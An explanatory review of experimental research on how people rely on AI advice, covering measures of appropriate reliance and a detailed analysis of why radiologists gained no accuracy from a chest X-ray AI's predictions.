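# Experimental evidence on how people use AI advice at work and in medical diagnosis

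## What counts as relying on AI advice appropriately?

Many people now make decisions at work with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A radiologist might read a chest X-ray alongside a software estimate of the chance of pneumonia, a doctor type a patient's symptoms into a chatbot, or a consultant ask one for a first draft. The person usually makes the final decision, on the theory that people will catch the system's mistakes. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science have tested that theory by giving AI advice to some people and withholding it from others. They measure whether people follow the advice, whether they follow it when it is right, and whether it improves their work.

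The experiments involve two kinds of AI. Predictive AI outputs a score or probability, such as a 70% chance that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Generative AI produces text, code or images on request, and a large language model is the kind that writes text. Reliance is much easier to measure with predictive AI, because a researcher can compare one number with the truth and with what the person thought beforehand. A page of generated text may contain a correct diagnosis, an unnecessary test and a useful reminder, and a doctor may use only one of them. The text also depends on the question the doctor types, so researchers have to decide who writes the question before they can score the AI alone.

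Whether a system counts as predictive AI depends on its output, whatever kind of model produces it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was one of the leading models in mid-2024, as predictive AI by having it estimate the probability that factual statements were true. Many of the best-known experiments used models from 2020 to 2024, and their scores for the AI alone apply only to those models.

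### Helping the person, beating the AI, judging the advice

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether the same 100 X-rays show a fracture. Both are right in 58 cases, only the doctor in 12, only the AI in 22, and neither in 8. The doctor therefore gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 92 right.

Now the doctor sees the AI's answers before deciding. Where the two agree, she keeps the shared answer, which is correct in 58 cases. Where only the AI is right, she adopts its answer 60% of the time, which adds 13.2 correct answers on average. Where only she is right, she switches to the AI's wrong answer 40% of the time, so she keeps an average of 7.2 of her 12 correct answers. Her score is 58 + 13.2 + 7.2, or about 78.

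The advice improved her accuracy by eight points, but she was still less accurate with the AI's help than the AI was alone, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI's answers unedited. Researchers call it complementarity when a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises the pooled results of 106 experiments, in which pairs on average fell short of complementarity.

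She can tell good advice from bad to some extent. She sided with the AI in 18 of the 34 disagreements. A doctor who sided with it in 18 chosen at random would have scored about 75, and she scored three points more than that. She would still have scored higher by always following the AI. If she were equally good at spotting the AI's mistakes and her own, she would have to pick the right side in 65% of disagreements to match the AI's score.

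Advice can also help people who have no such skill. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases. People who follow half of its recommendations at random are right half the time. One change to the display might raise their accuracy to 60% by getting them to follow 90% of the recommendations, with every override a mistake. Another might also raise it to 60%, but by getting them to follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Someone who looks only at accuracy would consider the two changes equally good.

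*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people more willing to follow the advice in general, with no detectable difference between right and wrong advice.

### The four cases

The most widely used way to measure appropriate reliance comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Each participant answers without help, sees the AI's answer, and can then revise their own. The researchers count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. The numbers in the table come from the doctor described above.

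| | Person adopts the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, person's first answer wrong (22 cases) | Correct reliance on the AI: 13.2 | Under-reliance: 8.8 |
| AI wrong, person's first answer right (12 cases) | Over-reliance: 4.8 | Correct self-reliance: 7.2 |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been right, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice when one's own judgement is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues use the table to calculate the share of top-row cases in which people switch to the AI's advice and the share of bottom-row cases in which they keep their own judgement. The doctor scores 60% on both.

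The first answer shows whether the AI misled a person or the person would have made the same mistake anyway. Many researchers do without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing definitions. Ten experiments counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme with a separate label for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. The AI is wrong in 20 of the doctor's 100 cases, and she ends up with its answer in 12.8 of them, including 8 in which she had made the same mistake on her own. If all 12.8 count as over-reliance, her rate is 64%. A stricter definition excludes the 8 shared mistakes, which leaves 4.8 of 12 cases, or 40%.

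The stricter count can also mislead. Schemmer and colleagues applied it to about 200 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple predictive model. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, participants who saw the advice without explanations switched only 30% of the time. When their first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time. The researchers interpreted the 30% as serious under-reliance. However, they had chosen the reviews so that the model would be right on exactly half of them, and these participants scored 55% unaided. The model was 86% accurate in general, but participants were given no accuracy figure, so it is hard to say that they should have followed its advice more often.

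### Judging the decision without hindsight

A problem with all these counts is that they depend on how each case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right, a loan officer who treats the two applications alike has relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, even though nothing could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge the officer's strategy. By their definition, people rely on an AI appropriately when they follow it in cases where it can be expected to do better than they would, and override it in other cases. Someone who is right 60% of the time therefore relies appropriately when they defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in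 a case where the AI errs.

The better definition of appropriate reliance is following AI advice when that improves the expected result and setting it aside when it does not. Researchers who use this definition have to work out what a sensible person could have expected, which is harder than checking responses against an answer key.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's answer in every case. The ideal decision-maker sees everything about the case and both answers, and knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, but does not know the outcome. Her average score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score of the better of two simple policies, always trusting the person or always trusting the AI. The score can be plain accuracy,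 or it can count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.

For the doctor, the baseline is 80. The benchmark is 92 only if something in the X-rays shows who is right every time. Suppose instead that the one useful clue is image quality. The AI is right in 17 of the 20 disagreements over sharp images and 5 of the 14 over blurred ones. The best policy is to side with the AI on sharp images and with the doctor on blurred ones, for a score of 58 + 17 + 9 = 84. An ideal chooser would follow the AI in 20 of the 34 disagreements, or 59%. Guo and colleagues call this rate the appropriate reliance level. The doctor followed the AI in 18, or 53%, so she relied on it slightly too little.

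They then split her shortfall of 5.6 points in two. If the ideal chooser could side with the AI only 18 times, she would spend all 18 on sharp images and score 82.6. The 1.4 points between 84 and 82.6 are the reliance loss, the price of following the AI too rarely or too often overall. The other 4.2 points, down to the doctor's 78.4, are the discrimination loss, the price of following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 4 points here:

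- reliance loss = (84 − 82.6) / (84 − 80) = 0.35
- discrimination loss = (82.6 − 78.4) / (84 − 80) = 1.05

Separating the two losses is useful because they need different remedies. Telling the doctor that the AI is right 80% of the time might correct how often she follows its advice overall, but it would do little to teach her that the AI's errors occur on blurred images.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with a predictive AI that the researchers had set to be about as accurate as the participants. The pairs achieved complementarity, but adding explanations did not improve their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little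 and that nearly all the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. In another, a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser would have gained little from consulting them, so better reliance could not have produced much complementarity.

The main analysis probably overstates the discrimination loss. When every case is unique, as with a written review, nobody can observe how often the AI is right in similar cases, so the analysis treats the recorded outcomes as if the ideal chooser could have predicted them. This brings back much of the hindsight that the method was meant to remove. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together, a deliberately cautious estimate, and reached the same conclusions. The method also assumes a choice between two answers,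 so it does not fit a doctor who estimates a probability of 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 35%.

### Weight of advice, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For answers on a scale, psychologists have an older measure, which they developed for advice between people:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and moves to 30% has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 25%. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People gave a weight of 32% to advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% to those described neutrally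 and 48% to those whose description suggested high quality. If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, the best weight is 50%, so people generally give their own opinion too much weight.

Averaging this measure can hide how a person uses advice. An average of 0.3 may describe someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick in which weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of coloured pixels with help from a machine, over enough rounds to study each person separately, and averaging was the most common strategy. The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate,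 because it then divides by zero. Most importantly, it does not measure who was right. A weight of 0.3 is far too low for an excellent adviser and too high for a useless one. Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the correct weight, provided one knows how good each source is and how much their evidence overlaps.

Researchers have used such measures to ask whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found an effect they called algorithm aversion. In their forecasting task, as Love and colleagues describe it, people who watched an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who watched a human make the same mistake. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed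 it came from an algorithm.

Experience with the algorithm partly explains why Dietvorst found algorithm aversion and Logg found algorithm appreciation, since Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's mostly had not. It cannot be the full explanation, because *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites work in which people moved less towards advice labelled as statistical than towards the same advice labelled as human. Neither tendency is a mistake in itself, since people are right to be averse to a bad algorithm.

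### What different kinds of study can establish

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI. The groups otherwise differ only by luck, so a large enough difference in their results shows that access to the AI caused it. This is the best way to learn whether AI helps the people in the trial. Researchers can test for complementarity, where a person with AI does better than either alone, only if they also score the AI by itself on the same cases. They can assess how well people judge the advice only if they know which pieces of it were wrong. In many trials in working clinics, researchers have neither piece of information.

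A vignette study uses a written case instead of a real patient. The researchers know the right answer, can give the same case to hundreds of doctors, and can include wrong advice without hurting anyone. Many vignette studies are randomised trials, in which the researchers randomly assign which doctors see the advice. Vignette studies work well for measuring how often doctors accept wrong advice when they receive it, but they can't show how many patients would be harmed, because the researchers choose how often the AI errs, the written history is tidier than a real consultation, and doctors may try harder or less hard when there is no real patient.

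In a staggered rollout, a company introduces a tool to some teams earlier than others, for example in January rather than June. Researchers compare the change among teams that have the tool with the change over the same months among teams still waiting for it. This can show effects on speed and output in real work, over a long period and among thousands of workers. Researchers have to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is wrong if, for example, managers start with teams that were already improving. Company records also seldom show what a worker would have answered without the tool, so researchers mostly can't detect over-reliance or under-reliance.

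Collecting that unaided answer can change how people use the advice. Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis covers a 2021 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who had to commit to a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure, though few people write down their own answer first in ordinary work. The participants were lay people or online crowd workers in 20 of the 22, and seven experiments used a simulated AI.

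## Do radiologists read X-rays more accurately with AI predictions?

In the most thorough experiment on this question, AI predictions did not change radiologists' average accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The study first appeared in 2023, and the revised version of August 2026 has somewhat different numbers.

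### How the experiment worked

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospital system. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each finding on a list, such as fluid around the lungs or a fracture. Radiologists usually also have a clinical history, which in this experiment meant the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch could be fluid, pus or blood, but a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely.

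Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI prediction, with the clinical history, or with both. For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and, where possible, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and had to answer a set of comprehension questions correctly.

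Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing one group with another would have taken a very large and expensive sample. Every participant therefore worked under all four conditions, in one of three arrangements:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 per condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
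- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients again with it.

The first arrangement cannot show how a radiologist's view of a particular patient changes. The second can, but only if radiologists forget the AI's earlier predictions. They seem to have forgotten them, since their estimates moved towards the predictions they were currently shown and not towards those from a previous session. The third avoids the memory problem but cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look.

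The researchers also needed a correct answer for each case. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order the tests that exist for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The researchers call the panel's result the diagnostic standard and measure error as the distance between it and a radiologist's estimate. For example, if a radiologist gives a 20% probability to a finding that the panel judged absent, the error is 20 points.

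### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The panel judged them present in only 15% of cases, so a reader who always answered "absent" would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't reward always giving the same answer. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

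CheXpert scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that best combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own estimate scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained some useful information that the AI's predictions did not.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates were 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their average error barely changed. It was 22.6 points with the X-ray alone and 22.9 with the AI prediction added. The margin of error around that difference is consistent with an improvement of at most about 2%. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the error by 4%. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

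The radiologists moved towards the predictions of an AI that read X-rays better than they did, but their accuracy didn't improve on average because losses in some cases offset gains of about the same size in others. Their error fell when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, with a prediction below 20%. When its prediction was in the middle of the range, their error rose and they made more wrong decisions about treatment.

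Suppose a radiologist reads the X-rays of two healthy patients. She gives the first a 30% chance of having a cloudy area, then lowers it to 20% after seeing the AI's prediction of 5%. Her error falls by ten percentage points. She gives the second a 10% chance, then raises it to 20% after seeing the AI's prediction of 45%. She has again moved towards the AI's prediction, but this time her error rises by ten points. Similarly, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists reported higher probabilities on average than they did without it.

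AI predictions improved accuracy in cases where the radiologist had been unsure without them, and reduced it where the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. Extra information should not reduce the accuracy of someone who weighs it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

### Who benefits

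About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. If a hospital could tell in advance who they were, it could give the predictions only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for ways to identify such radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), using data on 140 of the same radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction.

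The researchers first split the radiologists by how much they had benefited from the AI predictions. Error fell by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale in the half that benefited more and rose by 0.36 in the other half. They then tried to predict the split from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. Error fell by 0.09 points in one predicted group and 0.07 in the other, so these characteristics barely distinguished the radiologists who benefited more from those who benefited less.

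The weakest radiologists did not clearly gain more from the AI than others, though they had the most room to improve. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship between the two was too weak to distinguish from zero. A simpler analysis, which uses the same unaided cases to measure both, links each extra point of unaided error to about 0.3 points more benefit, but much of that link comes from chance. A radiologist who has a run of bad luck on her unaided cases looks unskilled, and when her luck returns to normal she appears to have improved, whether or not the AI helped. Radiologists who were better without the AI generally remained better with it.

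Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, qualifies this result with data on all 227 radiologists. Martin also considered calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with similar calibration, and better calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. The effect of calibration makes sense, since a person who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to take advice. But the evidence is fairly thin. Neither association is statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and the association with calibration also loses significance when calibration is measured in another common way. The average gain was also small. Martin counted a radiologist as correct if her estimate and the panel's were on the same side of 50%, and by that measure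 accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6%, or about one more correct answer in 190.

The AI's accuracy on a given case was a better predictor of whether it helped than any characteristic of the radiologist. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, and rose by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. The second group had only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the first.

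The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high raised the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, while predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7. The low predictions may have helped because the radiologists tended to overestimate disease. On the two main findings, their estimates averaged 23%, but the panel judged only 15% of cases positive, so lowering their estimates may often have moved them in the right direction.

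### How much depends on the panel

The most serious objection to the experiment is that five specialists can agree and still be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their standard can be wrong, but argue that patients would benefit if diagnoses came closer to the combined opinion of several experts. They also repeated the analysis with other standards. The last column of the table shows how much the AI changed the radiologists' error when they had no clinical history, as a percentage of their error with the X-ray alone.

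| Who or what sets the standard | Share of radiologists the AI beat | Change in error with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five specialists, average above 50% | 78% | +1% |
| Five specialists, average above 30% | 78% | about 0 |
| Five specialists, clear cases only | 61% | +5% |
| Other participants, reading with clinical history | 43% | +4% |
| Other participants, reading the X-ray alone | 48% | +9% |

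At best, the AI reduced radiologists' error by about 3%. That result came from comparing radiologists with the specialists' average probability directly, rather than first converting it to a yes or no. None of the alternative comparisons shows a large benefit, so the main conclusion holds up well.

The claim that the AI was better than most radiologists is less certain. When the other participants' readings were used as the standard, the AI ranked slightly below the middle of the group. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because those participants had worked without it and may have shared habits that the specialists lacked. It also exaggerates the harm from following the AI, since a radiologist who moves towards the AI's prediction often moves away from the readings of colleagues who never saw it. But even when the specialists' readings were the standard, the AI's rank varied by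 finding. It beat 89% of radiologists at detecting atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, but only 43% at detecting pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung.

A computed tomography (CT) scan, which shows the chest in cross-section, can be used to check X-ray readings without relying on other readers' opinions of the X-ray. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 920 emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan within four hours. A commercial AI and an emergency physician made partly different mistakes on the X-rays. Combining their findings caught more disease but also produced more false alarms. This supports the idea that people and AI can complement each other, but the two worked independently, so the study can't show how the physician would have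 used the AI's advice.

### Past patients and live practice

The participants knew that they were reading old cases and that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment. There is little sign that this made them try less hard than usual. They disagreed with the panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays as part of patients' care. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

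It is harder to tell whether radiologists would learn to use the AI better over months or years. The 33 who came back for four sessions showed no clear improvement, but that is a short time compared with a career. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year.

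The radiologists had clearly changed how they used the AI, but it is hard to say whether they had become more accurate. They might have learned that its warnings were usually right, or they might have begun checking them less carefully. Patient deaths did not change. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month, with no change in diagnostic speed, so the hospital may have benefited in ways that an accuracy experiment would not measure.

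### Newer imaging AI

CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better AI might help more. Many recent reader studies, in which doctors read a fixed set of images with and without AI, do report gains in accuracy. They usually report sensitivity (the share of diseased cases a reader catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases a reader correctly clears) as well as AUC.

The largest gain is in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026). Thirteen readers looked for abnormalities in fetal scans, and the AI raised their average AUC from 0.69 to 0.91. They caught 54% of the abnormal findings without it and 88% with it.

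*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026) is more informative because it also gives scores for the AI alone. Five readers examined brain scans chosen to include difficult strokes. With the AI's help, their sensitivity rose from 75% to 91%, while their specificity fell from 89% to 84%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 94% but a specificity of only 50%. The readers therefore picked up most of the strokes the AI could find without accepting most of its false alarms. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the readers and the AI did better together than either did alone (complementarity).

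Gains are often smaller when the readers are already good. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), six radiologists' AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.95, with no statistically significant change in sensitivity or specificity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) lists studies behind products approved in Japan, and most of the gains are modest. In one, 18 readers looking for nodules improved from 0.71 to 0.77. These studies were used to support product approval, so the list probably leaves out many tools that failed to help.

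Some recent results also seem to conflict with what Yu and colleagues found about experience. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026), less experienced readers gained the most, with three clinicians improving from an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.82. But two of those three were emergency physicians, while Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) also covers a wider range of people, including junior radiographers, and all six groups improved. Experience may matter more when some readers have never trained as radiologists.

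Radiologists don't always detect more cases with an AI's help, even when the AI detects many more than they do. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) concerns a bowel obstruction in children. The AI detected 82% of cases, while three radiologists detected 50% without its help and 48% with it. They did raise fewer false alarms with the AI, as their specificity rose from 77% to 93%, so they apparently used it to rule the condition out.

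For breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) pooled the available studies and found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

Commercial AI products for chest X-rays, the images that Agarwal and colleagues used, still vary widely. In a comparison of seven tools for detecting lung cancer, the weakest caught 21% of cancers and the strongest 78% (described in Hall, 2026, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*). In a prospective study of four commercial chest X-ray systems, the systems saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case, but false positives increased and accuracy did not improve (reported by the medical news site EMJ in *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*).

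## Why did radiologists gain nothing from a more accurate AI?

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as new evidence even when it came from the same shadow on the X-ray that they had already taken into account. Giving the AI too little weight would, on its own, only have made it less useful, but counting the same evidence twice can make it harmful.

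### Combining evidence with odds

Bayesian updating is easiest to follow in odds. A 30% chance of disease means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among people with the disease as among those without it. If an AI gives a certain score to 20% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, the ratio is 4. That score raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.71, or a 63% chance.

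Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Agarwal and colleagues then add two weights, following the economist David Grether, to allow for people who depart from Bayes' rule:

reported log-odds = b × log-likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log-odds from one's own reading

The weight b measures how strongly a radiologist responds to the AI. At b = 0 she ignores it, and at b = 0.5 she treats a likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were 2. The weight d does the same for her own reading, and a value below 1 pulls her estimate towards 50%. A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has both weights at 1. She doesn't need to lower b for an unreliable AI, because the likelihood ratio already reflects how reliable it is. An AI that guesses at random has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so its advice doesn't change her estimate.

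Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias, in this model, means that b is larger.

Bayes' rule also requires the right likelihood ratio. The radiologist has already looked at the X-ray, so she needs to know how much more common the AI's score is among sick patients with X-rays like this one than among healthy patients with similar X-rays. Signal dependence neglect means using the ratio for patients in general instead.

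### When the AI repeats what the radiologist saw

Suppose 760 patients have X-rays and 60 of them have pneumonia. A faint shadow appears in 30 of the 60 sick patients and 70 of the 700 healthy ones, so a radiologist who sees the shadow is right to estimate a 30% chance of pneumonia. The AI gives a middling score to 12 of the sick patients (20%) and 35 of the healthy ones (5%), so the score taken alone multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4.

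However, all 47 patients with the middling score have the shadow. Among patients with the shadow, the AI gives that score to 12 of the 30 sick patients (40%) and 35 of the 70 healthy ones (50%). The correct multiplier for this radiologist is therefore 0.8, and the correct answer is 12 in 47, or about 26%. The score is mildly reassuring because most sick patients with such a shadow get a different score.

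A radiologist who treated the score as independent evidence and gave it full weight would go from 30% to 63%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, which gives (in natural logarithms)

0.26 × log 4 + 0.88 × log(30/70) = −0.39

or about 40%. Her estimate rises by ten points when it should have fallen by four. Automation neglect actually limits the damage here, and persuading her to trust the AI more would make her less accurate.

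The error can also change what happens to the patient. Judging from the treatment decisions in the experiment, the typical radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding, which makes treatment or follow-up worthwhile when the probability of the finding is above about one third. Because she estimates 40% rather than 30%, the radiologist recommends treatment for a patient she would correctly have left alone.

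If the AI is well calibrated, the number on her screen is 26%. That looks like evidence of disease because only 8% of all the patients have pneumonia, but she had already put this patient's chance at 30%. The same confusion could explain why AI predictions between 20% and 60% tended to raise radiologists' estimates in the real experiment, since even an uncertain prediction was well above the usual rate of 15%. However, she ends up further from the AI's number than she started, whereas the real radiologists moved closer on average.

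Automation neglect alone could not have caused this. If a radiologist uses the correct likelihood ratio, gives her own reading a weight of exactly 1, and gives the AI too little weight, her estimate always moves toward the correct estimate but stops short of it. If her estimate crosses the threshold for treatment, the correct one has crossed it too, so the AI either improves her decision or leaves it unchanged. With automation bias, she can overshoot the correct estimate and cross a threshold that it does not reach.

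That guarantee requires d to be exactly 1. The estimate of 0.88 is close, but with a standard error of 0.01 it is distinguishable from 1, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to these radiologists. With d at 0.88, a radiologist at 32% would move up to 34% even if the AI's prediction contained no information, which is just enough to cross a threshold of one third. This two-point rise is small compared with the ten-point rise in the example.

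### Testing the model against its rivals

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights using the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI, treating the unaided estimate as the radiologist's own reading. To work out the correct update, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided estimates together. Radiologists may read the same X-ray differently on different days, so the researchers used other participants' readings of each case to correct for this noise.

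They compared three accounts of what the radiologists were doing. The last column measures how badly each one fits, so lower is better.

| Assumed behaviour | b | d | Misfit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the overlap with the AI | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allow for the overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allow for the overlap, using all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

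Statistical tests favour the first account over the other two (p < 0.001 in both comparisons). The AI's weight is well below the radiologist's own in all three accounts, so the case for automation neglect does not depend on which one is right. For the first account, a different estimation method gave the same weights, and including all the findings with AI predictions gave weights of 0.26 for the AI and 1.07 for the radiologist.

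The accounts also make different predictions about where the AI will do harm. The researchers sorted readings by comparing two updates, the correct one and the one a radiologist would make if the AI's evidence were independent of her own. In 22.5% of readings, the two updates go in opposite directions, as in the pneumonia example. The table shows how many percentage points the error changed with the AI; negative numbers are improvements.

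| Update that ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change | Perfect updating | Automation neglect only | Both mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

Weighting the rows by their shares gives an average change of about +0.2 points, consistent with the experiment's finding of no overall benefit. Perfect updating would have reduced error by nearly 8 points, or about a third. Only the account with both mistakes predicts harm, and it does so in the rows where harm occurred.

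The model predicts the size of the effects much less accurately. In the first row, the radiologists improved about five times as much as predicted. In the second, which covers over half of all readings and accounts for most of the harm, the model predicts almost no change. Signal dependence neglect is the best of the explanations the researchers tested, but something else probably affected the results too.

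### What the estimates take for granted

The largest uncertainty is in the radiologists' unaided estimates. The main analysis treats them as correct probabilities given what the radiologist saw, but the radiologists tended to overestimate the probability of disease. A radiologist whose estimate starts too high should lower it whatever the AI predicts. Some readings in the "wrong direction" row may therefore reflect overestimation rather than double counting, and some of the gain from perfect updating would come from correcting it.

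Agarwal and colleagues checked this by adjusting each radiologist's unaided estimates to match how often the panel found disease. The account in which radiologists ignore the overlap (signal dependence neglect) still fitted best, but the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. By these estimates, radiologists gave too little weight to both kinds of evidence and hardly favoured their own. The adjustment therefore weakens the claim that radiologists heavily discounted the AI much more than it weakens the evidence for signal dependence neglect.

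A low b also has more than one possible explanation. Someone who knows that the AI's evidence overlaps with hers might sensibly discount every prediction by the same rough fraction. The favoured model can't distinguish her from someone who ignores the overlap and distrusts the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. Few of them expressed distrust, with 16% saying afterwards that the AI was inaccurate and 13% that it was unlikely to help in practice. But a radiologist can consider an AI accurate and still not know how much a prediction of 40% should change her own estimate.

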